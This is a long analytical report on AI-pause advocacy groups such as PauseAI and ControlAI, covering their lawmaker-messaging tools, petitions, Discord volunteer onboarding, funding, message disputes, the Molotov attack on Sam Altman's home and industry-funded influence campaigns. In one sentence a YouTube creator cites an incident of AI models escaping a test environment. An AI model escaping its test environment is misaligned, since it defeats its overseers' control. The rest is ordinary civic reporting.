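Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a British campaign for a climate change law that began in 2005, persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. By comparison, ControlAI's 195,000 messages, at five per person, would have come from fewer than 40,000 people, most of them in a country with about five times Britain's population. Friends of the Earth had a staff of well over 100 at the time and a coalition of more than 100 other organizations.

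Based on the newest total, growth appears to have slowed in the first half of 2026. Up to January, people had sent an average of about 11,000 messages a month through ControlAI's tools. The total then rose from 160,000 to 195,000 by June, or about 7,000 a month. If the 195,000 includes only messages to American officials, the increase is nearer 45,000, or 9,000 a month, still below the earlier average. However, the page with the newest total might have been out of date, and the figure predates the rush of supporters in September 2026.

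Torchbearer gives a separate figure of 140,000 messages to lawmakers next to its description of MicroCommit, but counts them "along with ControlAI". MicroCommit's 1,500 users would each have had to send more than 90 messages to reach that total alone, so most of the messages must have gone through ControlAI's tools. Adding the 140,000 to the 195,000 would count many of the same messages twice.

### Petitions as contact lists

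Signing a petition takes even less effort than sending a prepared message. It can also give the organizer a name and email address for asking the signer to do more.

The best-known recent example is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October and asked its newsletter readers to sign and share. The total passed 100,000 within about a month, according to PauseAI, and 130,000 by March 2026, according to *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern*, the home page of PauseAI's German chapter. About three-quarters of those signatures therefore came in the first month, when the launch was in the news.

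Besides building a contact list, the Institute wanted to create "common knowledge" that experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A famous name helps more with that than another thousand signatures. The signers included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. When the total stood at 71,390, it included 5,000 signatures that the campaign organization Ekō had collected on the same petition.

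WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) is a clearer example of how a petition builds a list of supporters. WeMove Europe, a campaign organization that says it has more than 700,000 supporters, launched the petition with PauseAI in August 2026. The petition calls on the European Union's institutions and member states to lead efforts toward a temporary pause on dangerous AI systems until companies can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. It also makes demands on data protection, legal liability and AI as a common good.

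Signers have to say whether they want to know if the campaign succeeds. Those who answer yes also agree to hear about other campaigns and may get requests for donations. WeMove Europe says it will delete everyone else's data when the campaign ends and will not share data with third parties without permission. The partnership lets PauseAI reach a much larger audience, but because of this policy PauseAI does not automatically get the signers' addresses. To invite signers to a local meeting, a pause group would have to ask WeMove Europe to send the invitation or persuade the signers to sign up again.

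Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), which aims for a million signatures, sends signers updates on this and similar campaigns unless they opt out. That should produce a larger list than WeMove Europe's question, but probably a less interested one. The declaration calls for protecting human dignity, creativity and work, and for holding AI companies accountable. This is much less than a pause, so a signature is poor evidence of support for halting AI development.

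Before the India AI Impact Summit, PauseAI told the 1,000 people who had signed its petition to share it and to email their own country's AI policymakers (*Help increase momentum for the final week!*, 2026). It had set up a tool that drafted a personalized email in under two minutes.

Some campaigns let people sign a petition and contact a lawmaker in one step. Team Human, a campaign that YouTube creators launched in 2026, asks people to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements. In Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, signers enter their postcode so that the campaign can send their signature to their district representative. The Center for AI Safety is also to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The creators advertise more than 300 million subscribers between them, though many people must subscribe to several of the channels. One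 creator cites the environment and critical thinking as reasons for signing, another cites misinformation, and a third cites an incident in which AI models escaped a test environment.

Resistbot, which lets people sign letters to Congress by text message, hosts a smaller campaign of this kind. In the letter *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, a user named Kelly asks Congress to support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Kelly also asks for oversight of data centers' land, water and energy use, and for openness about the government's dealings with China over AI. The letter had 135 signers. After people sign, Resistbot encourages them to invite friends by text, put up posters and join a Discord server.

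The number of signatures depends heavily on who promotes the petition. Simon Guy Woolley started a petition on the British parliament's official site calling for a global ban on superintelligence, a demand close to that of the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It had 63 signatures in June 2026. The British government responds to petitions on this site that reach 10,000 signatures, so the petition could have triggered a government response, which an open statement cannot do, if one of the larger campaigns had promoted it.

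Totals from different petitions also overlap. PauseAI's draft list of five-minute tasks includes five petitions, among them the *Statement on Superintelligence*. A supporter who signed all five would be counted five times if the totals were added together.

### Wrong matches, duplicates and volume

Matching people to lawmakers by postcode is less reliable in the United States than in Britain. ZIP codes follow postal delivery areas, and some cross electoral district boundaries. The Center for AI Safety requires a full home address to find state politicians, whose districts are often small. Team Human asks only for a postcode, which cannot always identify the right member of the House. If a signature goes to the neighboring district, the office there may ignore it, because it has little reason to record the views of people who cannot vote for its member.

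The drafted text also makes emails easy for congressional offices to group. *Answer what matters*, a page from ModernAction, which makes another contact tool, describes how these offices log, sort, tag and tally what they receive. If 500 emails are identical, they may reach the lawmaker as one line in a summary. That may satisfy a campaign that wants to show how many people care, but a supporter who added a paragraph about their own job or children would want someone to read it.

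*AI safety we are not getting through*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that MPs get so many campaign emails that they read each one for a few seconds at most. It recommends visiting the MP in person, which gets 10 to 15 minutes of attention. In a comment on *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, one constituent described getting only automated responses, or sympathetic letters that committed the MP to nothing and might have been written by a language model. ControlAI's staff believe the messages still helped in aggregate by making the issue more prominent for MPs.

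Using AI to vary the wording would make duplicate emails harder to group. It could also make offices suspicious of every well-written email, including those people wrote themselves. A short, slightly clumsy note might then be more convincing than a polished one. The groups could encourage such notes by asking users to write the first two sentences before showing them a draft.

Published totals give campaigns little reason to do this. Sending an unedited draft to three offices adds three times as many messages to the count as spending an hour on one letter. PauseAI's builder is at a particular disadvantage because users send the emails from their own accounts and PauseAI has no automatic way to count them. Counting people instead of messages would remove the reward for writing to more offices. Counting replies would show more about how offices responded, and the Future of Life Institute is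 well placed to do it because replies to its users pass through its system.

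## Discord servers and volunteer platforms

A group may never hear again from someone who sends a prepared message. If it wants more from its supporters, it needs a place to meet them, find out what they can do and give them work. PauseAI, PauseAI US and ControlAI all use Discord for at least part of this.

### How a Discord server works

Discord started in 2015 as a chat service for people who play video games together. A "server" is an area of Discord that one community runs for itself. It is free to set up, and anyone with an invitation link can join in about a minute.

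Organizers divide a server into channels. A text channel is a running conversation on one subject, such as introductions or an upcoming protest, and a voice channel is a conference call that members can join or leave at any time. Organizers can also give members roles, which are labels such as "software team" or "France", and a role can give access to channels that other members can't see. Programs called bots handle routine jobs such as greeting new members.

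Each PauseAI team has a leader, a list of members, a folder of shared documents, a Discord role and a private channel, and can otherwise work as it likes. Separate teams welcome new members, handle publicity, maintain the software, give out small grants and manage the server. Creating the channel, role and folder for a new team takes a few minutes, but finding someone to lead it is harder.

### From the join form to a first task

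A newcomer to PauseAI can sign up through a form on the website or directly on the server. Either way, the onboarding team gets an automatic message, and a member offers the newcomer a one-to-one call. On the call, the team member asks the newcomer to take action with a local group, start a group where none exists, or join one of the international teams.

PauseAI's onboarding team also welcomes newcomers as a group, in a community call held every two weeks. Newcomers can go to a local social event as well or instead. For people who want to start straight away, PauseAI suggests sharing posts if they have five minutes, handing out flyers or writing letters if they have an hour, and going to a protest or meeting a politician if they have five hours.

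PauseAI asks regular volunteers for two to five hours a week over three months. One volunteer writes the newsletter and LinkedIn posts, another edits videos, and another tries to get PauseAI's leaders onto podcasts and video channels. Software volunteers need no particular experience, because PauseAI thinks they can learn everything on the job, but they have to sign a volunteer agreement. The onboarding team also has vacancies for friendly people who can host the welcome calls, write to new arrivals and follow up with them.

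If all goes well, a new member might introduce themselves on the server the day they join, speak to an onboarding volunteer that week and attend a welcome call the next. By the end of the month, they could have a role, access to a team channel and a first video to edit. But each step depends on a volunteer with only a few hours a week remembering to reply.

About 200 people apply to volunteer with PauseAI every month, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by Matilda da Rui, deputy director of PauseAI UK, and Fournes. A half-hour call with every applicant would take 100 hours a month. An onboarding volunteer gives roughly 9 to 22 hours a month, so PauseAI would need between 5 and 12 of them just to make the calls, and it would have to replace those who left after three months.

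Even before the rush of September 2026, newcomers were arriving faster than the federation as a whole could take them in, though da Rui and Fournes add that some chapters still had room. Half-hour calls with just 10,000 of the people who signed up in the rush would take 5,000 hours, almost three years of full-time work for one person. The team can't handle a surge of that size through one-to-one calls, however well it runs them.

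### What volunteers do together

In the first half of 2025, two volunteers, Ben and Severin, ran sessions on PauseAI's Discord server in which people wrote to their MPs at the same time. This probably takes no less time than using PauseAI's email builder alone, but people can ask for help when they get stuck, and an appointment is harder to put off than a vague intention. Ben and Severin also ran sessions in which volunteers practiced explaining AI risk in mock conversations. They encouraged others to organize similar events so that the two of them wouldn't become a bottleneck.

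Volunteers in PauseAI's Australian chapter share sample emails and compare the replies they get from politicians. A newcomer can ask an experienced volunteer to join a first meeting with a politician or to talk it over afterward, and someone who doesn't want to go can have another volunteer go for them. One volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting with their MP after sending a single letter, and asked one of the chapter's founders to attend instead. The chapter is fairly small and has also benefited from the global organization's advice and materials.

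Regular calls keep the wider network connected, and PauseAI has built a rapid-response system for urgent news. By mid-2026 it had used the system once, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos. Da Rui and Fournes report that many volunteers found the broadcast useful for explaining the news to people they knew.

### Other servers and the case for Telegram

ControlAI invites people to its Discord server to meet others who share the cause, discuss AI, read a daily roundup of AI news and learn what they can do. The invitation mentions no teams or vacancies. The server suits a campaign that mostly asks supporters to contact lawmakers, because the daily roundup gives them a reason to keep opening it, and they may see the next request when they do.

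When Ben and Severin compared groups in 2025, they found ControlAI's plan the most convincing but thought the organization had only begun to build what it needed to take in many volunteers. They considered PauseAI the best equipped to absorb new members. They were running sessions on PauseAI's server at the time, so they knew that group better than the others and may have favored it. Their comparison is also dated, because ControlAI has since started local chapters and PauseAI has had more newcomers than it can handle.

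PauseAI US has its own server and mailing list. Within the global federation, most local groups talk on the main Discord server, while some use WhatsApp or a separate server. PauseAI advises people who start a local group to pick a chat app popular in their area, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal. The organizer then posts an invitation link on the main server, and moderators add the group to a public list on the website.

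In *Alternative to Discord*, one volunteer wanted PauseAI as a whole to use a simpler app, calling Discord "a HUGE barrier to entry for your average uncle on the street". The volunteer wrote that Discord was good for strategy, media work and the most active members, but that PauseAI would not grow exponentially with Discord alone. The post quotes the Activist Handbook, an online guide for campaigners, which warns that people have to download an app like Discord, learn its many functions and get used to checking it. The guide suggests combining simple chat apps for newcomers with more elaborate tools for activists who are already involved.

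The volunteer set up a Telegram channel as a test, then asked for people to program a greeting bot, adapt PauseAI's texts and moderate comments. Work like this is the main drawback of a second app, because it takes more volunteers when the first app is already short of them. PauseAI's advice to local groups avoids much of this work, since neighbors can chat on an app they already have and only those who work with the international teams need to learn Discord. PauseAI could test how much of a barrier Discord is by checking how many people who fill in the join form ever post on the server.

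### Counting members

PauseAI has reported more than 1,500 people on its Discord server, an undated figure that may date from 2024. The highest published count, more than 2,000, was on PauseAI's website in June 2026 but could be much older, because the same page still listed hiring an organizing director as a plan and PauseAI had one by September 2025. Neither figure reflects the rush of September 2026.

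In September 2025, PauseAI also announced that it had grown to more than 600 members. These are presumably people who had formally joined the organization, whereas anyone with a link can join the server. The count of 2,000 people on the server appears beside a count of more than 100 volunteers, or about one for every 20 people.

Discord member counts tend to rise even when activity doesn't, because people who lose interest rarely leave the server. The number of people who post or join a call in a given month would be a much better measure of what the group can do.

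### From Discord to Notion

Until December 2025, a leadership team of about 20 people set PauseAI's direction, and different members came to each meeting. The team made many decisions on what da Rui and Fournes call a "sprawling" Discord server. Chat is a poor place to keep decisions because new messages soon push an agreement out of sight, and people who missed one meeting can easily reopen a settled question at the next without realizing it.

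PauseAI's written records were scattered across several tools. It listed Google Drive for documents, Trello for some teams' tasks, and Airtable, an online database, for tracking teams, volunteers and responsibilities. A volunteer looking for a decision might have had to search all of these as well as the chat.

By mid-2026 a small paid executive team had replaced the leadership team, and senior volunteers and chapter leaders could give their views through an advisory council. Decision-making had moved to Notion, a web service for shared documents and databases. The staff's rule is "if it is not written down, it does not exist", and they can record tasks and decisions in Notion as entries that others can search and sort.

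The onboarding team still greets newcomers on Discord, and volunteers still talk to each other there. Written decisions should help chapter leaders in other time zones most, since they can look up what the executive team agreed while they were asleep. However, fewer volunteers now take part in deciding. The old arrangement was probably slow, but it gave about 20 people a direct say, while an advisory council can only make recommendations.

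It is too early to tell whether the change has made PauseAI work better. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that the group had largely planned its most visible successes of early 2026, such as the London march in February, before the change. The rush of newcomers in September 2026 was a harder test, because someone still has to answer them even when good records help staff use their time well.

The new leadership is also setting up a database of whom the group has contacted and how they responded. PauseAI had already listed a system for tracking outreach among its achievements, but that system evidently wasn't enough. Until the group introduced Activoice, its tool for emailing politicians, it couldn't count how many people took part in a campaign, so it had little chance of finding out where it was losing people.

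### Catalyse and the snowflake model

The British chapter built its own volunteer platform, Catalyse, and launched it in the first half of 2026. Volunteers can start or join projects such as local events, research or visits to lawmakers. They claim clearly defined tasks that suit their skills, location and free time, and log their progress. The platform also offers small actions to newcomers, who can move on to larger projects.

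A request for a poster in a chat channel may get three offers or none, and a week later nobody may know whether the poster exists. On the volunteer platform Catalyse, the task has one person's name on it, and a volunteer who has been away for a month can read the project's updates instead of hundreds of messages. Project owners still have to check on volunteers, because the platform can't stop people from claiming a task and disappearing. In mid-2026, PauseAI was considering Catalyse for the whole federation.

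Humans in Control addresses the same problem with its snowflake model, in which trained volunteers lead their own teams. If three staff members each train eight leaders, and each leader recruits eight people, there are 24 leaders and 192 team members, and nobody is responsible for keeping in touch with more than eight people. If those 192 people joined a server instead, they would all depend on its onboarding team.

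Leaders in this model need training before they can recruit anyone, and if one of them quits, eight people may lose their only personal link to the group. Humans in Control therefore looks for volunteers who can give time regularly and take charge of a team or project. It also runs a remote program, partly because it recognizes that in-person organizing may grow too slowly to matter in the 2028 election.

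PauseAI takes a similar approach, which it calls recursive organizing. Chapter leaders are supposed to teach the people around them to do the work, then help the best of them lead. Da Rui and Fournes trace the idea to Ella Baker, who built parts of the American civil rights movement this way.

In Germany, a new PauseAI group starts when a potential local leader comes forward. A full-time volunteer plans a first event with the local people, travels to their city and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online. The new group then joins a monthly call with other local groups, and the national chapter tracks its results. The chapter also makes sure that the group can survive if its leader leaves, because some early PauseAI groups ended when one or two key volunteers got busy or moved away.

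### What coordination costs

PauseAI's total of less than $600,000 since 2023 is under $200,000 a year. It managed on this because almost everyone worked for free. At one point PauseAI had about €90,000 in the bank and described its spending as very low. It had given more than €40,000 in small grants to volunteers' projects. It also had a Google grant of $10,000 a month in advertising, although PauseAI's British chapter has protested against Google's AI laboratory.

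Paid work expanded in September 2025, when PauseAI announced funding from the Future of Life Institute and advertised jobs for a policy director, a community manager and leaders of its British and French chapters. That December, PauseAI appealed for €21,000 to support at least ten volunteers through 2026. Split among ten people, this would be €175 a month each, far less than a wage, but PauseAI argued it could allow someone with a few spare hours at weekends to lead a chapter.

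In about June 2026, da Rui and Fournes warned that the money would run out in October. They set out what three annual budgets would pay for:

| Annual budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The executive team and two volunteer conferences a year |
| About $1 million | An operations director, a policy director, a fundraiser, two regional organizers and money for new chapters |
| About $3.5 million | Five regional organizers, a content team, senior public affairs staff, paid campaigns and roughly ten times as much for chapters |

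PauseAI's lowest budget, labeled "survival", is at least 50% more than its average yearly spending up to that point. A paid team may coordinate volunteers better, but its salaries have to be paid every month. At the $1 million budget level, a policy director is still among the roles PauseAI hopes to fund, so it either never filled the job it advertised in 2025 or lost the person it hired.

A reader asked what chapter organizers should expect if the money ran out. PauseAI replied that it had just heard of a significant donation, which should last about two months. Two months at the survival budget would cost $50,000. If the money came close to running out again, the group planned to return to a volunteer-run structure.

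Losing global funding would hurt some chapters more than others. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, and the Australian chapter says it can carry on without global funding. PauseAI UK was more vulnerable because the global organization had covered all of its costs, about £100,000 a year.

PauseAI did not shut down in October. With the extra two months, the global organization's money should last until about December 2026. PauseAI doesn't appear to have announced whether it has secured funding beyond that, or how much the supporters who joined in September donated. On 25 November, Gates wrote that grassroots groups needed more money within weeks, and that a constant shortage can make organizations too cautious to act when they have the chance.

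## Conduct, message and takeover in open online groups

Anyone with an invitation link can join PauseAI's Discord server, and nobody can stop a stranger from posting elsewhere under the group's name. PauseAI deliberately keeps the server open. Its values include "transparency by default", so its meetings are also open and newcomers can see what goes on. PauseAI also asks members to be extra careful not to look crazy, because people often dismiss their concerns as crazy. This is difficult on an open server, since a journalist or a lawmaker's aide may judge the whole campaign by its least careful member.

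People can get the wrong first impression of a group even when nobody in it has misbehaved. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) describes how an attendee at one of the movement's conferences found PauseAI's strategy and messages more reasonable than expected. Most people never attend a conference, so they keep whatever impression they got online.

### Members who join for other reasons

A director of PauseAI Australia estimates from personal impression that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other AI risks or grievances. In response, the chapter keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. If someone brings up data centers, its volunteers try to stick to facts and steer the conversation back. This is manageable in a meeting where two or three experienced people do the talking, but much harder at a march.

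PauseAI invites some variety in its members' concerns. One of its values is "diversity in risks, uniformity in desires", meaning that members can worry about extinction, cybersecurity or democracy as long as they all want a pause. But some grievances lead to other demands. For example, an illustrator who wants payment for scraped work would not get it from a pause.

PauseAI organized its London march of 28 February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that marchers often mentioned data centers and water use, and that one musician wanted to license only legitimate uses of AI. One attendee guessed from the online sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought about three people for every one from PauseAI.

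Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, had tried to keep the two campaigns distinct. His chapter had its own sign-up page and its own demands, which focused on slowing frontier development. This kept PauseAI's contact list separate, but Miller could not control what people heard at the march. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone liked Fournes's speech but felt that general hostility to big technology companies had overshadowed the risk of extinction. A chant about "techbros" put this marcher off and started a long debate in PauseAI UK's chat about whether to use the word.

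Another attendee, who was considering a donation, complained that a PauseAI representative had given a speech without mentioning extinction. This person had noticed the same gap in British campaigns to contact MPs, though PauseAI's written positions do mention existential threats. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did speak of existential risk at the march. Both accounts could be right, because more than one person spoke for PauseAI and at least one of them focused on autonomous weapons. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, by a third attendee, makes the opposite complaint, that there was too much "doomer" rhetoric about artificial general intelligence.

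The organizers and the marchers also disagree about the assembly that followed. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who had come because of present-day harms converged on the demand for a pause. The prospective donor, who was there, saw no convergence, only tables of about eight people listing their concerns. At the table described in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, three people worried mostly about extinction and three mostly about other things. People at another table reported agreeing that users should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. The two attendees' recollections seem more reliable here than Da Rui and Fournes's summary, which was part of an appeal for funds.

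A full-time PauseAI volunteer defended the joint march, arguing that turnout rose and the message lost little. About 300 people came, compared with only a few dozen at PauseAI's protest the previous summer. The volunteer also argued that people who fear losing power to AI can easily come to worry about extinction. However, a broad march can keep some people away. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, praised a San Francisco march for its single demand, that the chief executive of each major laboratory commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. Sloan would not have joined a march against AI in general.

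Press coverage makes the causes even harder to tell apart. After describing Rehman's fear of extinction, Huck turned to job cuts, scraped artwork and the electricity that data centers use. A reader could easily conclude that PauseAI campaigns on all of these.

### Takeover by more skilled actors

A pause group could also keep its message intact and still lose control of the support it has built. In mid-2026 a supporter of pause campaigns passed on an argument to this effect from a private group chat whose members were largely hostile to stopping AI research. It runs roughly as follows:

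1. Campaigns for a halt create a large body of people who want something done about AI.
2. The campaigners are not highly skilled political actors.
3. When no skilled actor controls such a body of support, one soon takes it over.
4. The new leaders may want something else, and the supporters may not notice or mind.

On this view, campaigners should not build a movement they cannot defend. The historical example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator meant to protect the public from the railroads, which may have ended up using it to suppress competition. AI companies could similarly set up a sham self-regulatory body, get it onto the panel that decides which research to allow, and block everyone else's work while continuing their own. Or they could obtain a treaty exception for "safety research" and carry on under that name.

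One reader objected that even this outcome would involve less of a race than having no rules. The person who had relayed the argument replied that it could entrench the companies or leave China as the sole leader, making good rules harder to win later. The reader answered that campaigners should watch for this danger but still pursue regulation. Quiet negotiation might be safer because it creates no crowd for anyone to capture, but it gives up the public pressure that PauseAI thinks a pause requires. The person who relayed the argument still supports campaigning, and considers a takeover neither likely enough nor bad enough to outweigh the benefits.

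Da Rui accepted that the threat was real. She replied that PauseAI was not assembling a crowd that it could switch on for small favors, but training members who understand what they are asking for. The group relies on several defenses:

- Its one clear demand should make it obvious when someone substitutes a weaker one.
- Every chapter adopts the same values, mission, public positions and code of conduct. It can add to them but not contradict them.
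- Chapters use the PauseAI name under a brand licence, which the global organization can revoke.
- Local groups pass media requests to their national chapter, which passes important ones to the global communications director.

PauseAI also hopes that members will themselves notice attempts at capture. An Australian volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines that considered companies' contributions to catastrophic risk. When a director raised the idea at a meeting of national chapters, a representative who had worked on climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use the guidelines as cover, and gave examples of greenwashing.

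These defenses should work fairly well against a chapter that changes its message, but by mid-2026 the global organization had not finished taking control of the web domains and social media channels that chapters use. According to PauseAI, national groups typically have their own websites, accounts and legal entities. A chapter that lost its licence would lose the PauseAI name, but it could probably keep most of its members and start again under a new name.

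The brand licence would not prevent the scenario in the argument, because a company that captures a treaty panel does not need PauseAI's name. Preventing it would require people who read draft laws closely enough to catch the exception for "safety research". PauseAI leaves most of that work to policy organizations, and da Rui said the different groups would have to guard against this danger together. Central control also makes the global leadership a more valuable target. Da Rui cited the organization's structure and the leaders' record as safeguards, but conceded that there might be more to do.

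The director who had raised the investment idea may have given the better answer, which was that public concern about AI is growing anyway and is open to takeover, and that PauseAI exists to channel it productively. An organized group with imperfect defenses is probably safer than no group at all.

### The dispute over posts by PauseAI US's director

Elmore has said that her posts on X represent the worldview PauseAI US wants to convey. In them she confronts people who work at AI companies, and others in AI safety who associate with those companies. In mid-2026 one of the people she had criticized publicly called her posts about him, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Anthropic's Amanda Askell unfair personal attacks. He said she had repeatedly attacked him for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present, and that Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of halting AI development, had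 objected to her posts about Askell.

The critic said he had asked PauseAI US and the global organization several times to oppose the attacks, and that both had refused. He would not give money to either, but he had told some donors that PauseAI US made sense for them, given their values.

An employee of PauseAI US defended the substance of Elmore's message. He thought it morally wrong to join an AI company, whether as a researcher or in sales or design, while believing there is a serious chance that it will destroy humanity. He also rejected the critic's suggestion that her posts were the organization's top priority. Another reader, who had read her posts at length, liked much of what they found. They thought it useful for someone to confront people with the idea that they might be complicit, but were unsure whether her style was the best way to do it.

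The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The employee was defending the campaign's right to say that work at AI companies is seriously wrong, which will offend some people however politely the campaign says it. The critic was complaining about the personal attacks, which the employee's reply did not address. Da Rui said that Fournes, who knew the history better, would respond for the global organization after his leave.

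PauseAI's written code forbids name-calling and singling people out for ridicule in its own spaces, which include its events, online platforms and forums. The code probably doesn't cover Elmore's posts, because she writes them on her own X account and leads a legally separate organization. Her posts may still harm the global organization because the two groups share a name.

### Violence and moderation

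PauseAI requires nonviolence online and in the street. Its code for protesters includes a pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law and report violations. Its general code bans threats, including threats made by sharing someone's private information. Responses to violations range from an informal reminder to a permanent ban or a referral to the authorities. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* covers conduct on Discord, in group chats and at events, including contact with minors. Members report problems to a designated safeguarding contact. Complaints about that person or senior leaders are supposed to go to an outside contact, but the published code lists that contact only as "to be confirmed".

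The most serious case linked to PauseAI's server came on 10 April 2026, when someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a Molotov cocktail. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They allege that he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), he faces local and federal charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

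Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that none of them contained an explicit call to violence. Moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He held no role, attended no events and joined no campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as was standard after a ban, until colleagues realized that investigators might need them. Discord also banned him, citing "off-platform behavior", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

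Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quoted a December 2025 message in which Moreno-Gama wrote that midnight was close and it was "time to actually act". PauseAI did not say whether this was the message it had flagged. A moderator reading it in December would have seen many like it on a campaign server, and PauseAI's own list of values includes the sentence "We need to act", though the message looks ominous after the attack.

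He had also joined the forum of Stop AI, a separate group that protests at AI companies' offices in San Francisco. Stop AI says he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told yes, and never posted there again. The moderators enforced their rule but had no way to learn what he did next.

Stop AI's two founders previously took part in PauseAI. Elmore says she expelled them because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that one founder, Sam Kirchner, had threatened to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted a colleague during an internal dispute, and he was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence. Expelling people can protect a group's reputation, but the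 group loses any influence it had over them.

Researchers disagree about how much the campaigns' message contributes to violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, argues that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily conflate peaceful campaigns with violent ones. He thinks that ignoring public concerns can breed resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on such groups merely because they exist. PauseAI similarly argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint.

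The Altman case is weak evidence for either view. Moreno-Gama had access to a peaceful group for about two years and, by PauseAI's account, took no part in its work. A conversation with a volunteer might have got him involved or revealed that something was wrong, but it might have made no difference. Many people on PauseAI's server are strangers to the organizers.

### Industry campaigns and claims of foreign backing

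The AI industry's allies run their own online campaigns, one of which hid its funding from viewers. In April 2026 a marketing agency began offering lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI, according to *The Influence Machine*, which summarizes reporting by WIRED. The money came from Build American AI, a non-profit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future. Super PACs are American political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The agency picked women who post about family life to left-leaning audiences and gave them sample scripts about China taking American jobs. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* also described the campaign, and Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) condemned it as deceptive.

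Those scripts promoted American AI and did not target pause groups, but they show how well funded the groups' opponents are. Leading the Future has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. PauseAI's entire spending over its first three years would have bought fewer than 120 of the $5,000 videos. There is hidden money on both sides. *The Influence Machine* also notes that Public First Action, the main political fund in favor of AI safety rules, does not name all its donors.

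Another operation targeted advocacy groups. A website called The Wire by Acutus published 94 articles without naming an editor or owner, and detection software flagged 69% of them as entirely machine-generated. The site also used an AI interviewer that emailed people under the names of invented reporters, and one request went to the general counsel of Encode, an AI safety group. The journalist Tyler Johnston traced the site to consulting firms connected to Leading the Future's network. Open groups are easy targets for this because a fake reporter can join the server and look for an inexperienced volunteer. PauseAI's practice of passing media requests upward gives it some protection if new volunteers know about the practice.

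Opponents have also claimed that China is behind public resistance to AI, though the documented allegations concern data centers, not pause groups. In June, *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers* (Scott, 2026) reported that Republicans on a House committee saw "strong evidence" of influence campaigns linked to China. *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* (Nomani, 2026) reported the same month that Senator Tom Cotton had asked the Justice Department to investigate one such alleged campaign. By September, House Republicans also wanted the tax authorities to look into non-profits, according to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026).

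The Justice Department then warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government. Klippenstein (2026) argued in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* that the real targets were ordinary people who didn't know officials saw them as a security problem. A warning this broad could also worry pause groups, since they want a treaty that would restrain American companies and their marches attract opponents of data centers.

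A related charge is astroturfing, passing off a paid campaign as spontaneous public support. Unpaid volunteers do most of PauseAI's work. The group depends heavily on one donor, the Future of Life Institute, which Goldman names as its largest single funder, but it announced that funding openly. Da Rui and Fournes are still wary of seeming anti-establishment, partly because they believe parts of the industry are trying to portray local opponents of data centers as saboteurs or foreign plants.

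## The slacktivism critique and the experiments that test it

Even if a pause group's supporters are real, unpaid and well behaved, their clicks may do no good. Several of the studies below tested whether a small online act makes people less likely to do more for a cause, though none of the studies involved AI.

### The case against clicking

In May 2009, NPR (2009) carried an essay by Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, that called slacktivism "feel-good online activism that has zero political or social impact". Morozov grants that thousands of newcomers doing something tiny could help a campaign that needs attention. But he worries that some people who would otherwise have done more, such as handing out leaflets or organizing workers, will settle for the easier option. Established organizations would then gain publicity but lose good activists.

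Morozov was thinking partly of people under repressive governments, who have strong reasons to stay at home because protesters risk prison or torture. People who march through London, by contrast, mostly give up a Saturday afternoon. Morozov also admitted he had no good answer to his own question, and thought only very large surveys could settle it.

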